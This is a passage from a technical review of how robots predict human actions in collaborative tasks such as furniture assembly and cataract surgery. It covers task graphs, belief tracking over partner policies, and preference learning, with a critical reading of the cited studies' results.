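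The positions of the tokens also show how far the work has progressed. Höllerich (2025), in *Fluency in Dynamic Human-Robot Teaming with Intention Prediction*, uses a camera to follow an assembly as tokens moving through a net. A separate neural network, trained for each user during the work, predicts the next steps. This division makes sense because the rules of the task are the same for everyone, so the robot only has to learn each user's preferences. According to *Using Petri Nets for Context-Adaptive Robot Explanations* (2025), an earlier team used timed nets to reduce idle time on an assembly line with one person and two robots.

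In *Multiform Adaptive Robot Skill Learning from Humans* (2017), a person writes the first version of the Petri net and the robot revises it after watching demonstrations. Programs can also learn Petri nets from logs, a field called process mining, but Verwer and Hammerschmidt note that its methods have much more trouble than automata with context and counting, such as a step that must occur exactly three times. Assembly can require this kind of counting, for example when a table has four identical legs.

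A hierarchical task model represents a task as a tree, with the whole assembly at the top and single actions at the bottom. *DECAF* (Giacomuzzo, Terreran and colleagues, 2024) uses one for an IKEA chair with ten actions, including placing rails, carrying one side and tightening screws. Each branching point specifies whether the actions below it happen in a fixed order, one at a time in any order, or in any order with the person and the robot working simultaneously. People write the tree, and the program learns only what the robot should do at each stage.

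A language model can also write the graph. *RegulAR* (2026) uses one to turn instructions into a graph of steps and smaller actions, so that its system can tell a harmless change of order from a missing precondition. But written instructions often describe only one of the ways people do a job. When Seminara and colleagues gave Llama-3.1, a 2024 language model, only the names of the steps, its graphs scored between 51 and 59 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of proposed links that are right with the share of true links found. Newer models are much stronger, and full instructions contain more information than step names, so these scores are weak evidence of how well a current system would do.

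### What graphs add to next-step prediction

Learned graphs recover much of a task's real structure. On CaptainCook4D, a set of cooking videos, Seminara and colleagues' method scored an F1 of 87.8, against 73.3 for the best earlier method. The correct graphs were easier to recover there because the people in the videos had followed sequences drawn from them. The test on EgoProceL, where annotators decided the preconditions without seeing the videos, was more realistic. The method scored 72.3 on it, against 58.7 for the best alternative, Llama-3.1.

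Knowing a task's structure helps less with predicting the next step. Mao and colleagues tested their method on 18 tasks from instructional videos, such as changing a tyre and making a latte. It predicted the next action correctly 52.3% of the time, compared with 32.0% for an earlier method, Neural Task Graphs. Without the history of earlier steps, accuracy fell to 41.3%, so the history accounted for about half of the gain. Mao and colleagues point out that several next actions are often valid, but only the one in the video counts as correct. Depending on how the 18 tasks branch, 52.3% could be close to the highest achievable score or well below it.

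Seminara and colleagues also ran the future-step test of Ego-Exo4D, a large benchmark of filmed skilled activities. Their best method scored 73.5 and the strongest earlier one 58.3, but a uniform baseline scored 65.7, so the gain over no knowledge at all was about 8 points rather than 15. The test also measures how well a method predicts which steps are ready, meaning that their preconditions are complete, whereas a robot has to know which of the ready steps the person will choose.

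The gains are probably largest in tasks with many valid orders, because a simple model already predicts the next step correctly when each state has only one possible next step. *Learning Semantic-Geometric Task Graph-Representations from Human Demonstrations* (Herbert, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) used a different kind of graph, which represents the objects and hands in a scene and how they move relative to each other. It helped most when the actions and objects varied a lot between demonstrations, where simpler sequence models struggled.

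### Unseen steps, repeated steps and mistakes

If a person does something that no recording contains, such as laying a leg back down, the automaton has no arrow for it and gives it a probability of zero. The usual remedy is to add one to every count. For the state with one loose leg, the counts for attach, tighten, fit shelf and flip go from 2, 2, 0, 0 to 3, 3, 1, 1, so the two unseen steps get 12.5% each. With so few recordings, this gives a lot of probability to steps that make no sense. It also doesn't add an arrow, so the program has no next state and can no longer track the person's progress.

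Task graphs handle repeated steps poorly because each step appears in them only once. Seminara and colleagues either keep only the first occurrence of a repeated step or replace the recording with several versions that each keep a different occurrence. Keeping only the first turns "attach, tighten, attach, tighten, flip" into "attach, tighten, flip", which omits the second leg. Labels such as "attach second leg" would solve this, but the camera system would then have to count the legs.

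Steps that someone undoes are harder still to represent. If a person unscrews a leg, a task graph still treats the leg as attached because it can't return to an earlier state. An automaton can, but only if someone undid the step in a recording. Giacomuzzo and colleagues allow for changes of mind and for failures, which require a recovery action before work can continue. In their simulations of the chair assembly, raising each action's chance of failure from 10% to 40% lengthened the assembly by about 40%. Their system assumes that a failure is detected by the end of the action, so it doesn't cover a crooked leg that the person notices three steps later.

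Merging states can also make the model accept impossible sequences. In the table example, the states "two legs, both tight" and "shelf fitted" both lead to "flip", and only one recording reaches "shelf fitted", so Alergia would allow them to merge even at α = 0.95. This would create a loop in which a person could fit one shelf after another. To prevent this, Flexfringe has a setting that excludes rarely reached states from merging.

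Whether a learned model can safely allow impossible sequences depends on its use. On the HDFS logs, Verwer and Hammerschmidt first learned a cautious automaton, which raised 4,132 false alarms over about 553,000 normal sequences and missed one of 16,838 abnormal ones. A second automaton, learned with far more merging, allowed loops that the real system probably can't produce. It raised only 330 false alarms but missed 624 abnormal sequences. The looser model might suit a robot that only fetches parts, since it rarely rejects normal variations in how people work. The cautious model is better for a robot that is supposed to notice mistakes.

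Task graphs have shown their largest gains in detecting mistakes. The review *Vision-Based Mistake Analysis in Procedural Activities* (2025) describes graph-based models as the most prominent family of methods for detecting them. Seminara and colleagues' program flags a step if any of its preconditions has not been completed. On recordings of people assembling toy vehicles, it reached an average F1 of 75.9, compared with 56.1 for the best earlier graph method and 39.4 for PREGO, which predicts the next step without an explicit graph and flags a mistake when the actual step differs.

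Those figures come from tests in which the program received the correct label for every step. With labels from a camera system, the average fell to 53.5, against 46.2 for the best earlier method. The F1 for mistakes fell from 61.6 to 28.1. A cruder method based on counts scored 43.8 on mistakes but only 2.1 on correct steps, so it must have flagged nearly every step as a mistake. If the camera system misses an "attach leg" step, the next correct step looks like a mistake, and people would soon ignore a robot that raised such false alarms.

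Even with perfect labels, a model of step order can detect only mistakes of order. *Procedural Mistake Detection via Action Effect Modeling* (Guo, Pu and Kong, 2025) points out that many errors appear only in the outcome, such as an object in the wrong position. For example, someone assembling a table can attach a leg at the right moment but put the screw in crooked. To detect that, a program has to examine the table as well as the list of steps.

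## Inferring which policy the person is following

State merging can discard information about a person's habits. Suppose one surgeon opens the lens capsule with a cystotome and another with forceps. The operation usually continues the same way after either tool, so the program merges the two branches into one state. If surgeons who prefer the cystotome also tend to choose a particular tool later, the merged automaton can't use the first choice to predict the second.

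Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues deal with this by keeping a belief about which policy the person is following, alongside the automaton. They assume the person follows one of several known policies, that the helper can't see which one, and that the person may switch partway through the task.

### Updating the belief

Take two invented policies for cataract surgery. Surgeons following policy A open the capsule with a cystotome 90% of the time, and surgeons following policy B do so 20% of the time. The helper begins with a belief of 0.50 in each. When the surgeon picks up a cystotome, the helper multiplies each belief by the probability of that choice under the policy, then divides by the total. This is Bayes' rule, and for policy A it gives

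0.50 × 0.9 / (0.50 × 0.9 + 0.50 × 0.2) = 0.818.

Next comes the possibility of a switch. Say the surgeon has a 10% chance of changing policy at each step. A surgeon who is now following A either was following A and kept to it, or was following B and changed:

0.818 × 0.9 + 0.182 × 0.1 = 0.754.

The belief in policy A has therefore gone from 0.50 to 0.82 and then back to 0.75. If policy A gives some tool a probability of 0.9 as the next choice and policy B gives it 0.3, the helper's prediction for that tool is

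0.754 × 0.9 + 0.246 × 0.3 = 0.75.

With more than two policies, the calculation is the same. Write bᵢ for the belief in policy i, πᵢ(s, a) for the probability that policy i chooses action a at stage s, and Tⱼᵢ for the chance that someone following policy j moves to policy i before the next step. The two operations are

1. bᵢ becomes bᵢ πᵢ(s, a) / Σⱼ bⱼ πⱼ(s, a)
2. bᵢ becomes Σⱼ bⱼ Tⱼᵢ

The second operation prevents the belief from reaching certainty. With a 10% chance of switching, the belief in policy A can never exceed 0.9, however many cystotomes the surgeon picks up, so a few contrary actions are always enough to reverse it. The operation also makes old evidence fade. If both policies lead to the same actions for the next three steps, those steps provide no information about which policy the surgeon is following, but the belief still falls from 0.75 to 0.70, 0.66 and 0.63.

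### The oblivious partner

Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which the helper and the person choose their actions at the same time. The helper knows all of the person's past actions but not their next one. In the furniture and surgery versions, the helper's move is to guess the person's next action, and it scores +1 for a correct guess and −1 for a wrong one.

Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues assume an *oblivious* partner, who picks policies and switches between them without regard to what the helper does. Game theorists often assume instead that the other player is trying to win or trying to cooperate.

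An oblivious partner can still react to the helper in fixed ways. In one test game, rock-paper-scissors in which both players remember the previous round, one of the opponent's policies is to mostly copy the program's last move. This opponent counts as oblivious because the program's play never makes it switch policies. In the furniture and surgery tests, however, the policies depend only on the stage of the task, so the person ignores the helper. Real people adapt to a helper, and someone who finds the forceps already held out may take them instead of asking for the cystotome.

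The assumption also makes these two tests simpler than they need to be for the method to work. Because a guess doesn't change the state of the table or the person's next choice, the helper does best by always naming the most probable next action and gains nothing by planning ahead. Planning matters in another of the test games, because where the program moves now determines where it can go later. In that game, two players move around a circular corridor of 25 rooms, and the program loses points for being in or near the same room as its partner.

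### Why exact beliefs need unbounded memory

To plan ahead, a program has to work out the best action for every combination of task stage and belief, and the number of possible beliefs has no limit. In the two-policy example, suppose the surgeon keeps making choices that have probability 0.9 under policy A and 0.2 under policy B. The belief in policy A rises from 0.50 to 0.754, 0.846, 0.869, 0.874 and on towards 0.875 without repeating a value, so a table of beliefs would need a new row each time. Different histories also usually lead to different beliefs, and even with only two possible actions per step, there are over a million histories of 20 steps. Exact planning is undecidable when the length of the task has no limit, so no program can solve every case.

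Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues replace the endless list with an *information state machine*, a finite automaton that stores one approximate belief in each state. Each arrow between states is labeled with a task stage and an action. The helper starts in the state that gives every policy equal belief and follows one arrow each time the person acts, so it does no arithmetic during the task.

The information state machine is *λ-consistent* if its stored belief is always within λ of the exact belief, whatever the person has done so far. The distance between two beliefs is the sum of the absolute differences for all the policies. In the example, the beliefs 0.846 and 0.869 in policy A differ by 0.023, and the beliefs in policy B differ by the same amount, so the distance is 0.046. If λ were 0.05, a state that stored 0.869 could represent 0.846 and every later value in that sequence.

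*Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) notes that a small error can grow, because Bayes' rule can push the true and approximate beliefs further apart for some observations. If one estimate of the belief in policy A is 0.10 and another is 0.15, seeing a cystotome changes them to 0.33 and 0.44, which more than doubles the gap. The switching step then brings them closer together, because it moves every belief towards the middle. *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* (2013) uses the same effect to show that errors from repeated approximation stay bounded if each full update brings beliefs closer together.

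Nobody can check every possible history, so Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues check each arrow instead. For each arrow, an exact update must take every belief within λ of the one stored at its start to a belief within λ of the one stored at its end. An optimisation program searches for a belief that breaks this rule, and the arrow passes if it can't find one. If every arrow passes, the error stays within λ after each step, and so over a history of any length.

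They illustrate the check with rock-paper-scissors. The opponent has four possible policies. Three each pick between a different pair of moves with equal probability, and the fourth picks all three moves equally often. With λ at 0.25, an information state machine with eight states fails because the solver finds a belief exactly 0.25 from the stored belief that ends up 0.337 away after the opponent plays rock. A machine with 11 states passes.

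### Building the information state machine

The program builds the states and arrows one at a time:

1. It creates a first state with equal belief in every policy and puts it on a list.
2. It takes a state off the list and, for every action that some policy allows, calculates the exact next belief.
3. It checks an arrow leading to a state with that exact belief. If even this arrow fails, the program gives up.
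4. It looks for the nearest existing state within λ of the exact next belief. If an arrow to that state passes the check, it draws the arrow. Otherwise, it creates a new state with the exact belief and adds it to the list.
5. It returns to step 2 until the list is empty.

Every arrow in a finished machine has passed the check, so the machine is λ-consistent. The program might not finish, though, and Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues prove a condition under which it must. Let t* be the smallest entry in the table of switching probabilities, α_max the highest probability that any of the n policies gives an action, and α_sum the total of those probabilities over all the policies. The program always finishes if, for every action,

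t* > α_max / (α_sum + n α_max).

Switching multiplies the distance between two beliefs by at most 1 − n t*, and Bayes' rule multiplies it by at most α_max / (t* α_sum). When the condition holds, the product of these two factors is less than 1, so every update brings beliefs closer together and no arrow can fail at step 3. New states must also be a minimum distance from all the old ones, so only a finite number can fit.

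The condition holds only if the partner changes policy very often. For the two surgical policies, the forceps set the limit at 0.8 / (0.9 + 2 × 0.8) = 0.32, so the surgeon would have to switch in at least 32% of steps. For rock-paper-scissors, the limit is 0.15 for each of the three other policies, or 45% in total. Adding policies doesn't make the condition easier to meet. Since α_sum can't exceed n α_max, the right-hand side is at least 1/(2n), so with 14 policies the person would have to switch to one of the other 13 in at least 46% of steps.

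The program can succeed outside the condition, but not by much. In rock-paper-scissors with λ at 0.1, the machine had 6 states when the opponent switched half the time, 20 when they switched 40% of the time and 80 at 30%. At 20% the program failed. (Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues define the parameter they varied here as the chance of *keeping* a policy, but the sizes make sense only if it is the chance of changing one. An opponent with four policies and a 25% chance of keeping the current one would wipe out the belief at every move, so 30% should give a tiny machine.)

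The surgical example, with its 10% chance of switching, fails almost immediately. If the surgeon acts out of character just once, which isn't strange, and picks up forceps first, the belief in policy A drops to 0.19. If the surgeon then makes a choice typical of policy A, any small error in that belief grows by about 30%, and no arrow can pass the check.

This is a serious weakness, because people with steady habits should be the easiest to predict. A helper can still track such a person by updating its exact beliefs after each step. For 14 policies, that takes 14 stored numbers and a little multiplication, and rounding the numbers would rarely matter. An information state machine is worth building when a program has to plan ahead, or when someone wants a guarantee about every possible history before the helper is switched on.

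### What the guarantee covers

To choose the helper's actions, Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues combine the information state machine with the task model. The result is a finite decision problem that standard software can solve. They prove that approximating the belief costs at most K × λ in total reward, where later rewards count for less according to a discount γ:

K = (R_max α_max + γρ) / (1 − γ).

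R_max is the largest possible reward, which is 1 when the helper is guessing the next action. α_max, which has a different meaning in this formula, is the sum over all actions of the highest probability that any policy gives each one. It equals 1 if the policies agree and rises as they differ. ρ measures how sharply the best achievable reward changes with the belief.

If α_max is 2, λ is 0.01 and the discount is 0.95 (the value used in the test games), the first term allows a loss of 0.01 × 2 / 0.05 = 0.4, out of a maximum total reward of 20. The second term can add much more if ρ is large.

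The guarantee assumes that the policies and the switching probabilities are right. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues calculate that wrong switching probabilities can weaken it greatly. Suppose someone builds the machine for the two surgical policies with λ at 0.01 and assumes that the surgeon switches 40% of the time, when the true figure is 45%. Their formula then guarantees only that the error stays below 0.14. If the surgeon never switches, the formula gives no guarantee. They have no comparable result for wrong policies.

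### Results on furniture and cataract surgery

For their tests on recordings, Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues used flexfringe to learn an automaton for each task from three quarters of its sequences. They then turned each training sequence into a policy by noting which arrows of the automaton it used. A person following that policy chooses at random among those arrows, or among all actions at a stage the sequence never reached. Sequences that used the same arrows share a policy.

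The table gives the range of results for the settings at which the program finished. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues tried λ at 0.01 and 0.02 and assumed that the person keeps the same policy from one step to the next between 40% and 70% of the time.

| Task | States in task model | Policies | States in information state machine | Time to build it | Mean reward | Correct guesses implied | Mean probability of true action |
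|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | 18 | 7 | 189–3,547 | 1–22 min | 0.14 | 57% | 0.41–0.43 |
| TV bench | 18 | 13 | 425–2,852 | 2–17 min | 0.20–0.21 | 60% | 0.39–0.40 |
| Coffee table | 15 | 12 | 279–1,441 | 2–8 min | 0.18 | 59% | 0.41–0.42 |
| Cataract surgery | 36 | 14 | 207–2,404 | 2–27 min | 0.29 | 64% | 0.51–0.53 |

The mean reward depends only on whether the helper's guesses were right, while the mean probability of the true action also reflects how confident the helper was. A correct guess earns +1 and a wrong one −1, so a share p of correct guesses gives a mean reward of 2p − 1. A mean reward of 0.287 therefore means that about 64% of guesses were correct.

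In their introduction, Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues claim only "upto 40% accuracy" with more than 30 possible actions. That figure is close to the mean probabilities for furniture, but the share of correct guesses implied by the rewards is considerably higher, so anyone quoting the result should specify which score they mean.

The assumption of frequent switching probably explains part of the gap between the scores. Suppose only one of 12 policies passes through some stage of the task, and the helper is certain that the person was just following it. With a 50% chance of switching, the belief in that policy falls to 0.5. The other 11 policies hold the remaining 0.5, spread evenly over all 32 actions, so the helper gives the right action a probability of about 0.5 + 0.5/32 = 0.52. The helper still predicts the right action, but with much less confidence than the evidence justifies. A robot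 that acts only when this probability exceeds a threshold would hold back too often.

The work appeared in the proceedings of the 16th International Workshop on the Algorithmic Foundations of Robotics. The published version corrects a formula for the switching probabilities, but its scores are the same as in the preprint.

### How much the scores show

Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues compare their method only with random guessing, which is a very weak baseline. They don't report a score for always predicting the most common next step, although the automaton already contains the counts needed to calculate it. Without that score, we can't tell whether their 57% to 60% on furniture beats a program with no beliefs.

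Their results suggest that the beliefs had little influence on the guesses. For the drawer, the mean reward was 0.137 at all six settings, although the number of states in the information state machine varied almost twentyfold. For cataract surgery, it was 0.287 at all five settings that worked. The mean probability of the true action did rise slightly, from 0.407 to 0.430 for the drawer, as the assumed chance of keeping a policy increased. Running the same test with the belief fixed at equal weights would be a simple way to find out what the beliefs add.

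One reason may be that the helper discounts earlier evidence so quickly. With 12 policies and a 50% chance of keeping the current one at each step, less than a tenth of the evidence remains after three steps on which the policies agree. If a surgeon's choice of tool for opening the capsule helps predict a choice ten steps later, the helper has lost nearly all of that information by then.

The recordings don't justify such frequent switching either. Each policy comes from one person's complete sequence, so everyone in the training data follows a single policy from start to finish. The upward trend in the mean probability also suggests that a higher chance of keeping a policy would have given better predictions. But at 70% the program ran out of time or failed for the TV bench and the coffee table, and for cataract surgery it had already passed its one-hour limit at 60% with λ at 0.01. Doubling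 λ roughly halved the number of states and barely changed either score, so a larger λ would have allowed a higher chance of keeping a policy with little effect on the scores, at least until the construction itself failed.

The cataract score is especially inflated, because half the events in a complete recording are withdrawals of a tool already in use. If the helper predicted every withdrawal correctly, an overall score of 64% would mean it predicted only 29% of insertions correctly. The true figure for insertions is probably higher, because Al Hajj and colleagues recorded up to three tools in use at once, and the helper can't always tell which will be withdrawn first.

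The surgical test is also very small. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues used 25 operations, probably the ones with public tool labels. They trained on about 19 of them and obtained 14 policies, so most of the policies describe a single operation. Because one surgeon performed nearly all the operations, the policies probably reveal little about habits. Testing used only about six operations, so one unusual case could shift the score by several points.

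The drawer is a better test of the idea because its roughly 67 training sequences produced only seven policies. Many people must therefore have used exactly the same arrows, and these groups may be real ways of working. But the drawer has the lowest share of correct guesses in the table, so having fewer, better-supported policies was not enough to make people easier to predict.

It is also unclear how the labels were made. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues write that a neural network labelled the actions in the furniture videos and identified the tools in the surgical ones. But Ben-Shabat and colleagues and Al Hajj and colleagues used human annotators, then tested neural networks against the human labels. The 32 furniture actions match the human list, so Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues probably used the human labels and misdescribed them.

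The source of the labels changes what the scores mean. If people made the labels, the helper always had a correct record of what had happened so far, and the scores are an upper limit on what it would achieve with a camera. If a network made them, the scores already include some recognition errors. Labels from a camera system can lower scores a lot, as the drop in mistake detection with task graphs showed.

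### Partners who change their minds or respond

*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) describes a later program that estimates which skill its teammate is using and allows for the teammate continuing with it or switching to another, much as in the two-step update above. But it takes its starting belief from counts of the skills the teammate has already completed. A furniture robot could do the same and learn how often a particular person changes their way of working, whereas Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues choose a switching rate in advance and apply it to everyone.

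*I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that detects when a person changes goal while the two cook together from a set of up to 30 recipes. If the partner seems to be making a salad and then picks up chocolate, the robot checks whether any known way of making the salad could include the actions so far. If none could, it concludes that the goal has changed and works out which earlier actions are still useful for the new one. Chopped fruit, for example, could go into either a smoothie or a parfait. A belief with a fixed switching rate doesn't make this distinction, because it discounts all old evidence at the same speed.

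Ghose and colleagues' robot also actively helps to find out the goal. It does the jobs that many recipes share and leaves the person those that only a few recipes need, so the person's next action reveals more. They report that this approach identified the new goal quickly and shortened the task compared with three other methods, including a Bayesian one that only observes. The approach relies on the two partners taking turns and on nobody repeating an action, so it would need changes before it could help attach four identical table legs.

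*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes how a robot can find the moments that reveal the most about a person's goal. For each state of the task, the robot calculates how much the policies for different goals disagree about the next action. A state where they all agree reveals nothing. In cataract surgery, the choice between cystotome and forceps would be revealing, but injecting the gel beforehand would not. A helper that only guesses, as in the furniture and surgery tests, can't steer the person towards revealing moments. A robot that does steer people partly gives up the oblivious-partner assumption, because the person's next action now depends on what the robot leaves for them to do.

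The risk of updating a belief too late is clearest in simulation. In *Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation* (Naik, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), two robot arms shared a 60 by 40 cm workspace, and one changed its behaviour once per episode, for example from helping to getting in the way. After the switch, the arms came within 10 cm of each other an average of 2.34 times when the other arm carried on as if nothing had changed, and 1.11 times when it used a method for detecting the change.

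That comparison included ten methods, one of them a version of Bayesian inference over the partner's type. All the detectors found the switch within five time steps, or a quarter of a second. Within three steps, the best of those that received no extra information found it 86% of the time, and the Bayesian method only 30%. Naik and colleagues found that the detectors led to similar numbers of close approaches, from 0.99 to 1.29, so detecting the switch at all mattered more than detecting it a tenth of a second sooner. The partner was a program with four types of behaviour that always switched exactly once, and the detectors had trained on the same kinds of switch. A person assembling furniture may drift from one habit to another over several steps, with no single moment to detect.

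## Learning how a particular person prefers to work

Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues' helper can recognise a way of working only if someone in its recordings worked that way. A robot working with a new person must also learn that person's habits from the first few things they do. *Improving Human-Robot Collaboration on Assembly Tasks by Anticipating Human Actions* (Nikolaidis and Gupta, 2023) describes two shortcuts. Many people build things in similar ways, so a robot can look for earlier workers who resemble the new one. A person also tends to approach different jobs similarly, so a robot can learn from how they did a smaller job.

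### Grouping people who build alike

Nemlekar, Modi and colleagues (2021), in *Two-Stage Clustering of Human Preferences for Action Prediction in Assembly Tasks*, recorded people assembling an IKEA bookcase from 17 parts, which takes 32 connections. They treated the connections as the person's job and bringing the parts as work a robot could do. Their program predicts which parts, if any, the person needs before each connection. It works as follows:

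1. It divides each recording into *events*. An event is a run of connections that need the same set of parts, such as fitting all the shelves one after another.
2. It groups people by the order of their events. To measure how different two orders are, it counts the changes that would turn one into the other. Adding an event, deleting one and moving one to a neighbouring position each count as one change.
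3. Within each event, it groups people again by the order in which they needed the parts.
4. When a new person starts work, it finds the group whose members began in the same way, and predicts from that group.

The last step uses Bayes' rule, which here reduces to counting. Suppose eight of the ten people in group A and one of the five in group B began with the same events as the new person. The probability of group A is then 8 / (8 + 1) = 0.89. The program chooses A rather than averaging over the groups, takes the most likely order of events in A, and counts again within the current event to decide what to bring. If the person rejects the part and fetches another, the program adds the correction to its record of that person's actions.

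Nemlekar and colleagues recruited 20 people, of whom 18 finished the bookcase. The researchers gave no instructions about the order but asked everyone to plan ahead and work as fast as possible. Although the number of possible orders is enormous, 14 of the 18 joined all the long and short boards in one run. The program sorted people into three groups by order of events, then split those who fitted all the shelves in a row into two smaller groups. One group attached every shelf on one side before starting on the other side, and the second attached both sides of each shelf at once.

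The study tested the predictions by leaving out one person at a time and forming the groups from everyone else. Grouping by individual connections predicted 69.3% of deliveries correctly, grouping by events 79.6%, and grouping in two stages 82.0%. Events help because two people who fit the shelves in different orders still need the robot to bring the same thing, another shelf. The second stage adds less than one correct delivery per bookcase. The study doesn't include a baseline for these scores. With 17 parts and 32 connections, the first of which needs two parts, at least half of the connections need no delivery, so a robot that always predicted "bring nothing" would score 50% or more.

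At least four of the 18 people fitted no group, and many of the errors involved them. If someone begins in an order that no group member used, the count is zero for every group, so the program picks a group at random. Other errors occurred when people with identical histories chose different next actions.

The robot test was only a demonstration. COVID restrictions prevented a full study, so two participants built the bookcase in two prescribed ways while a robot arm brought the parts. An experimenter typed each connection into the system by hand, so the demonstration doesn't show that the robot could have followed the work itself. Nemlekar and colleagues also tested the assistance in an online assembly game. Of the 80 players recruited, the 52 who completed everything averaged 55.8 seconds with help and 66.9 without. But everyone in the recordings used to train the game's helper followed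 the same general order of events, so the game tested only the second stage.

### Learning from a short practice task

Grouping requires recordings of other people doing the same job, which may not exist for something like a custom satellite. The new worker could demonstrate the job first, but Nemlekar told Dawson (2023), in *Robots Predict Human Intention for Faster Builds*, that nobody wants to assemble a whole aeroplane just to teach a robot their preferences.

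In *Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks* (Nemlekar, Guan and colleagues, 2021), 19 graduate students did a six-step practice task, which took about four minutes, and a 17-step model aeroplane assembly, which took about nine. Four of the practice steps covered the four combinations of low and high physical and mental effort. Screwing in a short bolt took little of either, screwing in a long bolt took more physical effort, threading a wire through three small spacers took more mental effort, and threading a longer wire through six took more of both. The students rated the physical and mental effort of every action in both tasks.

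The two tasks have different steps, so the program carries over what the person seems to care about. It describes each action by six features. Two record whether the action uses the same part or the same tool as the previous one. The other four give credit for doing physically or mentally demanding work early, or for leaving it until late. Each person has a weight for each feature, and the program models them as trying to maximise the weighted sum, called the *reward*.

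As an invented example, suppose attaching a wing takes a physical effort of 0.8 and screwing in a propeller takes 0.2, and the person has a weight of 1 for leaving physical effort until late. The reward for an action is its effort multiplied by the share of the task already completed. Screwing in the propeller when the task is 10% complete and attaching the wing when it is 90% complete gives a total reward of 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74. The reverse order gives 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26, so the program predicts the propeller first.

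Working out a person's reward weights from their behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*, because ordinary reinforcement learning does the reverse and learns behaviour from a given reward. The program starts with random weights and calculates how someone with those weights would do the practice task. It compares the total of each feature in that behaviour with the total in what the person did, adjusts the weights to reduce the difference, and repeats. Many sets of weights can fit equally well, so the *maximum-entropy* version used here picks the one that matches the features while assuming as little else as possible about the person.

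The learned weights predicted 86.6% of actions correctly on the aeroplane. Choosing at random among the allowed actions scored 54.3%, but random weights scored 82.8%. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from the choice of features and the constraints on the order. Knowing the person adds 3.8 points, or less than one step in 17. The gain was larger at the first step, where the program was right for 11 of the 19 students, compared with one in three by chance. A better test of personalisation would compare each person's own weights with the average weights of everyone else.

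One student kept working on the same part where possible and left physically hard steps until late, and the program predicted 15 of that student's 17 steps. It got the other two wrong because the student's last practice steps also happened to be mentally demanding, which led it to infer a preference the student didn't have. Another student left the propeller hub until the end, apparently for fear of breaking the propellers, but the model had no feature for fragile parts.

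### Choosing the practice task and correcting the weights

A practice task can fail to reveal a preference. If every action that uses the screwdriver also uses the same box, someone who likes to keep the same tool and someone who likes to keep the same part will behave identically. In *Selecting Source Tasks for Transfer Learning of Human Preferences*, Nemlekar, Sivagnanadasan and colleagues (2024) therefore used a program to generate 600 six-step tasks and score each one. For each possible set of preference weights, the program finds the other sets that fit the same practice behaviour and calculates what share of them would also produce the same behaviour on the real job. A task's score is the average of these shares, so weights that differ but lead to the same actions on the real job don't lower it.

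With 19 people and the model aeroplane, predictions were 81% accurate after a high-scoring practice task and 75% accurate after a low-scoring one with the same number of steps. In an online assembly game with 22 players, accuracy was only 42% after the most informative task and 36% after the least informative. Nemlekar and colleagues noticed that many players changed their preferences from one task to the next, which undermines the approach.

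A robot can also correct the weights during the real job. In *Transfer Learning of Human Preferences for Proactive Robot Assistance in Assembly Tasks* (Nemlekar, Dhanaraj and colleagues, 2023), 18 people did the same practice task and built the same aeroplane, with a robot arm bringing the parts. After each wrong prediction, the program fits new weights to the steps so far and to simulated versions of the remaining steps, which are based on the old weights. The simulated steps keep two or three actions from determining the weights for the whole job, but they also slow the correction of weights that were wrong at the start.

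| Starting weights | Corrected during the job? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| From the practice task | Yes | 81.8% |
| Random | Yes | 79.2% |
| From the practice task | No | 76.9% |

Correction during the job raised the score by about five points, and the practice task raised it by less than three, so a factory might reasonably skip the practice task when the first few errors would do little harm. The uncorrected score is almost ten points below the 86.6% from the earlier study, although the tasks were the same. The robot may partly explain the gap, because participants now had to hand back each tool unless they needed it for the next step, which gave them a new reason to group steps by tool.

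To find missing features such as fragility, the program shows the person a list of possible considerations and asks whether one of them matters. It does this when the person takes an action more than three steps earlier or later than predicted. Nemlekar and colleagues tested this on ten more people after removing "keeping the same part" from the model. Accuracy was 84% with the question and 71% without it. The test favours the method because the researchers already knew which feature was missing and had put it on the list. In simulation, adding a feature after every error gave worse predictions than adding one only after large errors.

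A robot can also use an inferred reward to decide when a person's help is worth having. Sengadu Suresh, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Open Human-Robot Collaboration using Decentralized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a table whose legs a robot can position alone but can't screw in without a person. Their program learns one reward for the whole team from demonstrations, including a penalty for keeping someone occupied. In a simpler simulation, in which three firefighters put out three fires, it called in the second and third only when needed. The second worked an average of 9.3 steps per run and the third 8.3, compared with 10.3 for all three when nobody could join late. A team reward doesn't capture differences between people, so a robot would still need to learn who prefers to screw in each leg straight away.

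### Following a goal that changes

Grouping and practice tasks are both ways to identify a lasting habit. *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (Huang, Mun and colleagues, 2025) instead presents a method that follows what a person is trying to do from moment to moment, at several levels of detail arranged as a tree.

In their test, a person lined up the two halves of a wire connector at each of four places on a table, and a robot pushed them together. The lower level of the tree contains the places the hand might be heading for, which are the four connectors, the tray of parts and the robot. The upper level contains two ways of working. If the hand is heading for a connector or the tray, the person is working alongside the robot, and if it is heading for the robot, the person wants to guide the robot's arm by hand, usually to repair a failed push.

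Thirty times a second, the program measures how well the wrist's movement fits each target. In an invented example, the two ways of working are equally likely, and so are the five targets under "alongside". The movement scores 0.6 for connector 2, 0.05 for each of the other four targets, and 0.04 for the robot. The program first works up the tree, averaging the five scores under "alongside" to get (0.6 + 4 × 0.05) / 5 = 0.16. The score for "guide the robot" is 0.04, so "alongside" has a probability of 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.04) = 0.8. The program then works down the tree. If the person is working alongside the robot, the probability of connector 2 is 0.6 / (0.6 + 4 × 0.05) = 0.75, so its overall probability is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6.

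Like the belief updates in the previous section, the program allows for the person changing their mind. It uses a 99% chance that the person keeps the same intention from one measurement to the next, and therefore a 74% chance that they keep it for a full second.

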